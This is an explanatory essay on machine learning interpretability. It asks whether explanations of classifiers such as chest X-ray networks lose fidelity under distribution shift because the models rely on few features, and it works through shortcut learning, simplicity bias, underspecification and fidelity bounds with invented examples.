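# Do explanations of learned models fail outside the training distribution because the models rely on few features?

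## What is an explanation of a learned model, and in what ways can it fail?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. To build a chest X-ray classifier, for example, engineers feed a neural network many thousands of X-rays, each labelled with the patient's diseases, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The finished network takes a new X-ray and returns a score for each disease. Nobody can tell how it reaches that score by reading its millions of numbers, so researchers build explanations, which are simpler accounts of how a model reaches its outputs. The usual explanation for an X-ray classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that raised the score.

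Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained classifiers of this kind on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US government research hospital, and ran them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. A radiologist at Stanford might open an image on which the classifier has flagged a collapsed lung, with a heatmap highlighting the lung. The radiologist would want to know whether the heatmap accurately shows what the classifier did, and whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Moving to a new hospital can change the answer to either question without changing the answer to the other.

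### What changes at a new hospital

A feature is a property of the input, or a direction in the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), that the model can use to reach its output. In a chest X-ray, a white patch in the lung is a feature, and so is the marker that a technician places beside the patient to show left from right. The marker has nothing to do with disease, but markers differ between hospitals, so if one hospital treats sicker patients, its marker will predict the label. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions.

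The training distribution is the population of inputs that supplied the training data, here X-rays taken at NIH. Other X-rays from that population are in-distribution, even if the classifier has never processed them. Inputs from a different population are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use is a distribution shift. P denotes the training distribution, Q the new one, x an input and y the right answer. Shifts differ in which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

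In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). New scanners and new ways of positioning patients are common causes. In the data of Chapagai and colleagues, the beam entered from the front of the chest in 38% of the NIH images, compared with 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view. A model can still fail when the correct rule stays the same, because it learns from a finite sample. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) points out that such a sample may favour a simple function that works where training inputs are dense but fails where the new inputs lie.

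Under label shift, or prevalence shift, the frequency of each answer changes (P(y) ≠ Q(y)), but the appearance of each disease does not (P(x|y) = Q(x|y)). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) counted pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a white patch appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of X-rays without it, at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, a Mount Sinai patient with the patch has pneumonia with probability (0.342 × 0.8) / (0.342 × 0.8 + 0.658 × 0.1), or about 81%. At NIH, the same calculation gives about 9%, so a model that learned from Mount Sinai X-rays how strongly the patch indicates pneumonia would raise many false alarms there.

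Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer that a new disease rate does not explain. In the simplest case, the distribution of inputs stays the same but P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of ground-glass opacity, a hazy greyness in the lung. Certain patterns that were labelled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 might be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia" afterwards. Hospital records undergo similar changes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital from twelve years of records at a Boston hospital. They found a major shift in both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, which they traced to the switch to a new edition of the international disease codes. Predictions worsened across that switch.

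Other papers distinguish more kinds of shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe acquisition shift, when the scanner changes; annotation shift, when the labelling policy changes; and manifestation shift, when the disease itself shows up differently in the body. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, list a corresponding fourth kind, conditional shift, for changes in P(x|y). These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A hospital can often correct for label shift by rescaling the model's outputs to the new disease rate, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same correction can badly distort the outputs when the real cause is a new scanner. A move between hospitals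 usually involves several kinds of shift.

### Kinds of explanation

The heatmap is a kind of attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, also produce attributions. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, fitted to imitate the complex one. It may be local, covering inputs near a single example, or global, covering the model's whole behaviour.

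Other explanations describe the inside of the network. Some reduce its computation to a few internal parts, and researchers test these by ablation, which means removing or neutralising parts and seeing how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to interpret each direction. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a study in which Ben Glocker's group froze a disease-detection network and trained a new final layer to predict patients' race from its activations. This worked, but it worked equally well with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so the group could not conclude that the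 disease detector relied on race.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with the model it explains; many papers call it faithfulness. Let f be the model and g the explanation, treated as something that also yields an output for each input. Then the fidelity of g on a distribution D is

F(g, f; D) = E[a(g(x), f(x))], with x drawn from D,

where E denotes the average and a measures agreement on one input. For yes-or-no outputs, a can be 1 when g and f give the same answer and 0 otherwise, and fidelity is then the share of inputs on which they agree. For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared difference between g(x) and f(x), where a lower number means higher fidelity. The right answer y appears nowhere in the definition.

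Fidelity depends on the distribution D, so a fidelity figure is incomplete without it. Burger illustrates this with a small neural network that separates two classes of points on a plane. For each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary, he fitted a surrogate to the network's outputs on randomly scattered neighbours, then measured disagreement on fresh neighbours. The average squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as high, within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. The overall figure is a weighted average across regions, and only 4.3% of the sampled neighbours fell in the inner region, so the poor agreement there hardly affected it. The network f and the surrogates g were the same in both measurements. A distribution shift also changes the weights of regions, and it can add regions that previously had no weight. *Robust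 and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) therefore reports the percentage by which fidelity drops between the training data and deliberately shifted data.

A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If a classifier flags 2% of images, the "explanation" that it never flags anything agrees with it on 98% of them. Burger therefore compares g with a reference predictor r on the same inputs, using 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f), where D(·, f) is the squared disagreement with f. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no improvement on the reference. With a constant guess as the reference, his surrogates averaged 0.742 over the full neighbourhoods and 0.258 close to the points they were meant to explain.

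Heatmaps fit this scheme awkwardly because a heatmap yields no output to compare with f(x). Some are also accurate by construction. Chapagai and colleagues note that in networks whose last step averages over positions in the image, the standard class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the disease score. This holds for X-rays from Hanoi as well as those from NIH. However, the general statement people draw from looking at many maps can be false, for instance "this classifier flags a collapsed lung when the lung's edge is visible". Such a statement predicts what f will do on the next X-ray, so it can serve as g.

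### AUROC

Judging whether the classifier is right requires a separate measure, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

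AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, but a hospital that flags every score above 0.5 would then flag nobody. Something similar happened when Chapagai and colleagues tested their convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) at Stanford. Its average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and its AUROC for fluid in the lungs was still above 0.82. Yet with the alarm threshold set at NIH, the share of fluid cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. In Hanoi, its average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which the researchers attributed partly to cleaner labels.

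AUROC also depends on the population in which it is measured. Zech and colleagues pooled test images from Mount Sinai and NIH and ranked them by hospital alone. This ranking reached an AUROC of 0.861 because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, but it would score 0.5 within either hospital.

### Loss of fidelity and loss of accuracy

An explanation that works well at NIH can fail at Stanford for two reasons. The explanation may lose fidelity, meaning that g no longer matches f, because the classifier responds to something in the Stanford images that the explanation does not mention. Or the classifier may lose accuracy, in which case g still correctly describes the rule that f follows, but that rule no longer gives the right answers. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between misleading explanations that come from an unfaithful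 explainer and those that accompany a wrong prediction.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, produced something like each of them in one experiment on California house prices. He trained a neural network on homes from the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to imitate it, and tested both on the poorest and richest tenths. He measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

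| Homes tested | Surrogate's fit to the network (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the poorest homes, the network predicted prices nearly as well as before, but the surrogate fitted the network much worse. For the richest, the surrogate fitted the network as well as before, but the network's error grew by almost 80%. The low-income result needs caution because R² measures the surrogate's error relative to the spread of the network's outputs. A group of homes with similar predicted prices will therefore score lower even if the surrogate's errors are no larger. The high-income result is clearer, and it shows that a surrogate's continued fit to the network is not evidence that the network is still accurate.

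When an explanation loses fidelity, people who rely on it form false beliefs about the model. A hospital committee that approved the classifier because its described rule made medical sense has in effect approved a rule other than the one described. The classifier may still be right about most patients, in which case the harm appears later, when staff try to predict its errors. Bove and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation can lead people either to trust a system without good reason or to reject it.

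In a loss of accuracy, the user's beliefs about the model are true but the model's answers are wrong. A faithful explanation can still help if the user can see that the model's rule does not suit the new hospital. For example, "scores are high when the image carries Mount Sinai's marker" would be an excellent warning at any other hospital. The danger is that people take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the answer is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether sensible-looking heatmaps indicate correct answers by measuring how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and using that to separate correct flags from false ones. For the convolutional network, the AUROC was 0.484 at NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The distance between the model's score and the alarm threshold separated correct flags from false ones better at all three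 sites.

The two failures also call for different checks and repairs. A hospital can measure fidelity on its own X-rays from the first day, because this requires only the outputs of f and g. If fidelity is low, the hospital can fit a new explanation without changing the classifier. It needs confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy, and it has to recalibrate, retrain or replace the classifier to restore it.

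### The claim and its rival

Trained networks tend to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect others, a tendency known as simplicity bias. This could make a model less accurate when conditions change, but the claim here concerns fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model. An explanation g may match a model f closely on the training distribution P but much less closely on a different distribution Q, so that F(g, f; Q) is well below F(g, f; P). The claim is that fidelity drops because f relies on only a few of the features that predicted the answer under P. If so, the drop should be smaller for a second model that uses more of those features and has an equally thorough explanation.

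The rival claim is that the explanation g fails because it omits something the model f computes, which rarely affects the output under P but often does under Q. If so, the size of the drop depends on what g omits, regardless of how many features f uses, and a more complete explanation of the same model would reduce the drop.

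## Why do trained models rely on few features?

Training data usually fit several different rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. On images without this link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

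Geirhos and colleagues gave the name "shortcut learning" to a problem that researchers had studied under several other names, such as dataset bias. They sort decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both and fails only out of distribution, where the intended rule still works. In one example, a network learns to tell images of stars from images of moons. At least three rules separate them in-distribution: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). In-distribution testing therefore cannot show which rule the network has learned.

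Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources, the data and the training objective. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The training objective rewards any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it defines them, so standard image networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Neither source explains why a network that could use both position and shape would use only position.

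### How learning one feature slows the others

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and each example affects the adjustment in proportion to the network's remaining error on it. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, an example's push on the network's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. An untrained network gives about 0.5, so the push is about 0.5. Once a simple feature has raised p to 0.99, the push is 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. This factor scales the updates to every weight, so the network then learns any remaining features very slowly. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

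The outcome then depends on which feature the network learns first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured this on Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs combined with land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. At intervals during training, they gave the network the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. Its response to the background levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird.

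They also analyzed a simplified model of training, in which α is the share of examples whose background matches the bird, and βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the background and the bird as features. They proved that if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, then early in training the network's expected loss is lower than random guessing would give on matching images and higher on mismatched ones. At α = 0.95, the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird for this to happen. The error on mismatched images stays large, so they keep pushing the network to learn the bird, as long as the training set contains some.

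### The scrambling test

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure this competition exactly. In one of them, each input has 50 coordinates, and every coordinate determines the class by itself. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, which takes four cuts. The researchers defined a feature's simplicity by this count. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled them:

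1. Run the network on test inputs and record how well its scores separate the classes.
2. Replace the first coordinate of every input with that of a randomly chosen input, and leave the rest alone. The coordinate keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries any information about the label.
3. Run the network again. If its scores now separate the classes no better than chance, it depended on that coordinate.
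4. Restore the first coordinate, scramble all the others together, and run the network once more. If its scores stay the same, it ignored them.

Shah and colleagues summarised each run by the area under the precision-recall curve, which resembles AUROC in that 1 is perfect and, with equally common classes, 0.5 is guessing. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the area from 1.0 to 0.5. Scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' scores. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy from them when the researchers removed the simple one.

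Four standard image networks also showed this pattern on images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. They classified the images perfectly using only the digit, although one of the networks got 95.4% right when trained on the vehicles alone.

In a further test, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test inputs right. They got at least 98% of the training inputs right, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature, so little error remained to drive learning of the complex features.

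Shah and colleagues built these datasets to expose the effect, and they only conjecture that it holds more widely. Nobody can list the features of ordinary photographs in advance, so *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses a different measure. A frozen, pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those numbers. They then counted how many directions in the space of those numbers the classifier relied on, using mixed inputs that took a few directions from one image and everything else from another. On Waterbirds, when three directions came from one image, the classifier's answer matched that image's label 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% accuracy on unmixed images. A second classifier, trained without those three directions, also scored well, so the first had left useful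 information unused.

This is weaker evidence than the scrambling result because one direction can combine several properties of an image. Any two-class linear classifier depends on a single direction, however many properties contribute to it.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well in-distribution. Their finding suggests that simplicity alone does not decide which features a network uses.

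Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but in the standard equations the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infectious, and the second to a peak with about 5%.

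Image networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well, but they differed in how closely their associations between jobs and women matched the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

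D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. In those cases, the most accurate in-distribution model has to use the shortcut, so every well-trained model should share the defect. Under underspecification, a model that avoids the shortcut may score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Simplicity bias is compatible with this. When one feature is far simpler than the rest, as in Shah's data, every network relies on it. When several are about equally easy to learn, the random seed may determine which the network uses.

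### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature wins. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels and then whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message in bits is

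L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the cost of describing the rule p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p costs compared with the best possible prediction. Marty and colleagues propose that a network ends up with the rule that minimises this total.

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter message up to 2,500 images, where the shape rule's saving of 0.4 bits per label equals the extra 1,000 bits needed to describe it. Beyond that, the shape rule gives the shorter message. More data can therefore move a network from a shortcut to a more complex feature. However, if a shortcut predicts every training label, D(p) is zero and no amount of data from the same distribution will displace it. This fits the main result of Shah and colleagues, but their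 test with the 95% feature fits less easily. The account implies an eventual switch in that test, but the networks had not switched with a training set large enough to learn the complex features on their own.

More training data can also make a network less accurate outside the training distribution. The most accurate rule in-distribution may be a complicated one that depends on quirks of the training data, and a network will learn it once there are enough examples for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the rule's longer description. With fewer examples, the network learns a simpler rule that may work better on other distributions.

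Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had many.

In the other version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself because the same colour indicated opposite labels in two halves of the data. A watermark along the edge of each image showed which half it belonged to, so colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, but a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns to use them. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on shape at first, then less as they switched to combining colour with the watermarks, which would not help on images with unfamiliar patterns. When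 there were more patterns to memorise, the networks needed a larger training set before they switched.

Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. To estimate L(p), the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up their excess error before they learned it. This makes a feature "simple" if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so the theory cannot predict which features will be simple for a new architecture. The tests also used small networks and features that were easy to separate. Even under these conditions, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

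Simplicity can be an advantage in larger models too. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models, which match images to text, to respond relatively more to coarse patterns than to fine detail. Models with a stronger bias toward coarse patterns did better on OOD images, while more complex models were more robust to images altered to fool them. Simplicity here means smoothness, whereas in Shah's datasets it means the number of cuts, so the two results do not conflict directly.

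### Features encoded and features used

The scrambling test shows which features affect a network's output, but not which features the network has learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated the two questions in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Most classifiers compute a list of activations from the input, and their last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of those activations. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The frozen layers cannot learn new features, so any improvement has to come from features they already encoded.

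They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handles worst.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

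Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell by between about one and five percentage points, since the shortcuts had been useful there.

These networks had been pretrained on large general datasets, so they may have learned features of birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on paired images like Shah's, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image below. When the digit predicted every training label, the networks got 0% right in the worst group, where the two halves indicated different labels. Yet a new classifier fitted to their activations could identify the lower image with high accuracy when it was a second digit or a piece of clothing, though not when it was a car or truck. When the digit predicted 99% or 95% of the training labels, the new classifier worked for vehicles too. Both sets of results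 can be right, because in their own paired-image experiments Shah and colleagues studied only shortcuts that predicted every training label and looked only at the networks' outputs.

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) suggest why a last layer neglects features that the network encodes. They trained a network on coloured digits and examined the 32 activations that feed its last layer. Twenty-six closely tracked colour and only four tracked shape. Suppose two features are equally informative, but one appears in d activations and the other in one. They proved that, in a simple case, the classifier with the widest margin between the classes gives every activation the same weight, so the repeated feature has d times as much influence in total. Training tends towards wide-margin classifiers, so a feature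 can dominate just because it appears in more activations.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the retraining data has a better balance of groups, which some methods had introduced without using group labels. Retraining gave no improvement when the data had the same mix of groups as the original training data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* had earlier reported large gains even with few examples from the worst group in the retraining data, which suggested that retraining might help by itself. Retraining also depends on the network having learned both the shortcut and the intended feature. In a related result, Fazla and Hashemi raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 percentage points with ordinary training on a carefully selected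 10% of Waterbirds.

### What "relies on few features" can mean

Networks that rely on few features can differ in how much they encode about the others. When networks were trained from scratch on images of a digit above a car or truck, and the digit perfectly predicted the label, they seem to have encoded little about the vehicle. Networks trained on digits and clothing did encode the clothing, but it did not determine their answers.

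The phrase "rely on few features" describes the Waterbirds networks poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on images whose background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on a test set that included mismatched backgrounds. On birds against plain grey, it reached 94% without retraining, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network used both the bird and the background, but the background often outweighed the bird. The researchers found that its score for each class was roughly the sum of a contribution from each. For example, if the bird adds 2 points towards "landbird" and a lake adds 3 towards "waterbird", the network answers "waterbird", but it would answer "landbird" without the lake.

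The claim about explanations concerns only the features a model uses. A feature that never affects the output cannot make an explanation of that output wrong, even if a probe can read the feature from the activations. But a feature that others outweigh on some inputs may still decide the output on different inputs, and so make the explanation wrong there. The number of features a model relies on therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it, as fidelity does.

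## Does relying on few features make an explanation fail by itself?

An invented example with three features is enough to answer this question. Suppose a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds using yes-or-no features. Feature x₁ is 1 if the background is water, and x₂ is 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird. The correct label is always x₂. The two features agree in 98% of training photographs but in only 50% of later ones. In both sets, waterbirds and landbirds are equally common among the photographs where the features agree and among those where they disagree.

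Another feature, x₃, is 1 if the photograph is a close-up. Close-ups make up 1% of the training photographs and 40% of the later ones. Mismatches are equally common among close-ups and other photographs.

| Case | What the model goes by | What the explanation says | Fidelity, training → later | Accuracy, training → later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background | Background | 100% → 100% | 98% → 50% |
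| 2 | Background | Bird | 98% → 50% | 98% → 50% |
| 3 | Background, except in close-ups, where it goes by the bird | Background | 99.98% → 80% | 98.02% → 70% |

### Case 1: the explanation names the right feature

The model, an extreme product of simplicity bias, answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and its explanation is exactly that rule. When the background no longer predicts the bird, the model's accuracy falls to 50%. The explanation's fidelity stays at 100% because it gives the same answer as the model on every possible photograph. As Burger notes, a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a model's errors.

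Using few features can even make a model easier to explain completely. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it. If people can understand programs of up to C bits, and K(f) is at most C, then that shortest program is a perfect explanation.

Rao also shows how to approximate a smooth function by dividing the range of every feature into equal intervals and giving one output for each cell. Suppose the features run from 0 to 1 and the output never changes faster than the input. Approximating the function to within 0.1 everywhere then takes 5 cells with one feature, 64 with two and about a trillion with ten. These numbers apply only to this method, since some functions of ten features, such as their sum, have much shorter descriptions.

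A model with one feature can still use it in a complicated way. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict x·sin(x), plus some noise, from the single input x. The network reached an R² of 0.98. The best linear surrogate had an R² of −0.01 against the network, about the same as a constant guess. The surrogate used the same single feature as the network, but it failed even without distribution shift because a straight line cannot follow that curve.

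### Case 2: a correlated stand-in

Here the model still relies on the background, but according to the explanation it relies on the bird. The explanation matches the model's predictions on 98% of training photographs because the bird usually matches the background. When bird and background are no longer correlated, fidelity falls to 50%. The model is the same as in case 1, so its reliance on few features cannot account for the difference.

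*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* contains a more extreme version, in which the two features are perfectly correlated in the training data. An explanation that names the wrong feature then has 100% fidelity, but loses it once the features become independent. The usual methods look for the explanation that best imitates the model on the training distribution, where the right and wrong explanations do equally well. The paper proposes choosing the explanation that does best in the worst case over a set of shifts, including changes to one feature alone. In the bird example, replacing the water behind a duck with grass would change the model's answer but not the explanation's, which would expose the mistake before any later photographs arrived.

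A stand-in can also make a model look better than it is. Anyone who believes that this model relies on the bird will expect it to be right every time. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) produced a similar effect on purpose. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then an explanation that mentioned neither and relied on features such as previous jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation instead of the classifier's actual rules.

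Lakkaraju and Bastani also derived a condition under which a misleading explanation like this exists. It involves three quantities:

- a is the disagreement between the classifier and its best explanation of any kind.
- r is the disagreement between the classifier and the best substitute model that does without race and gender.
- s is the extra disagreement that results from keeping race and gender out of an explanation of that substitute.

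There is then an explanation that doesn't use race or gender and disagrees with the classifier on at most a + 2r + s of cases. If a is 5%, r is 3% and s is 1%, this explanation omits both features but still has a fidelity of at least 88%. The better the other features predict race and gender, the smaller r can be.

Narrow reliance can make this kind of failure larger. Suppose a broader model answers "waterbird" only if both the background and the bird indicate one. The explanation "it goes by the bird" is then wrong only about waterbirds on land, which make up 1% of training photographs and 25% of later ones. Its fidelity falls from 99% to 75%, compared with a fall from 98% to 50% for the model that uses only the background. But the explanation is also less wrong about the broader model, since it includes one of that model's two features. A complete explanation would keep a fidelity of 100%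 for either model.

### Case 3: an omitted branch

This model uses the background in ordinary photographs and the bird in close-ups. The explanation mentions only the background, so it is wrong for close-ups in which the bird and background don't match. These make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of training photographs and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of later ones.

The model uses three features and is more accurate on later photographs than the model that uses only the background (70% against 50%). Yet its explanation loses about 20 percentage points of fidelity, while the accurate explanation of the background-only model loses none. Adding "except in close-ups, where it goes by the bird" to the three-feature model's explanation would bring fidelity back to 100% without changing the model.

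An ordinary check on training data would probably miss the omission. A random sample of 1,000 training photographs has an 82% chance of containing no disagreement, and a sample needs about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Trained networks may have similar branches: internal circuits that affect the output only on new kinds of input.

Relying on few features therefore does not by itself make an explanation fail. An explanation can fail if it replaces a feature the model uses with a correlated one, or if it omits a branch of the model's logic. Three invented cases cannot show how often real explanations have either fault.

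### How fast disagreement can grow

Let d(x) be 1 if the explanation and the model give different answers on input x, and 0 if they agree. Suppose that no input is more than W times as likely under the new distribution Q as under the training distribution P, so that Q(x) ≤ W × P(x) for every x. Then

E_Q[d] = Σ Q(x) d(x) ≤ Σ W P(x) d(x) = W × E_P[d].

Disagreement can therefore grow at most W-fold. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove this for a model's errors against the true labels. Their argument does not depend on where the labels come from, so it still holds if the model's outputs replace the labels and the explanation replaces the model.

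In case 3, W is the largest ratio in this table:

| Photograph | Share of training | Share of later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, ordinary | 97.02% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Match, close-up | 0.98% | 20% | 20.4 |
| Mismatch, ordinary | 1.98% | 30% | 15.2 |
| Mismatch, close-up | 0.02% | 20% | 1,000 |

So W is 1,000, and the bound allows disagreement to rise from 0.02% to 20%. It rises by exactly that much because the explanation is wrong only about mismatched close-ups, whose share grew the most. The stand-in explanation in case 2 also reaches its limit, since mismatches become 25 times as common and disagreement rises from 2% to 50%. In case 1, disagreement starts at zero, so the bound keeps it at zero. The number of features the model uses does not appear in the bound.

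The bound is often too loose to be useful, because W can be enormous even when each feature changes only a little. If 20 independent yes-or-no features each go from appearing in 10% of inputs to 20%, an input with all 20 becomes 2²⁰ (more than a million) times as likely. The bound would then allow a disagreement of 0.02% to grow to 100%.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses an average of the ratios instead of the largest one. It applies this to prediction errors, but the same step gives a bound on disagreement:

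E_Q[d] ≤ √(E_P[(Q(x)/P(x))²]) × √(E_P[d]).

With the 20 features, the first square root is about 2.9, so a disagreement of 0.02% can grow to at most 4.1%. In case 3, the square root is about 14.4, so the limit is 20.4%, just above the actual disagreement of 20%.

### Inputs that training never included

Both bounds require every later input to have had some chance of appearing in training. Suppose the training data contained no close-ups, but the model still went by the bird when given one. The explanation "it goes by the background" would have a fidelity of 100% in training and 80% later, and no value of W can account for that rise in disagreement from zero to 20%.

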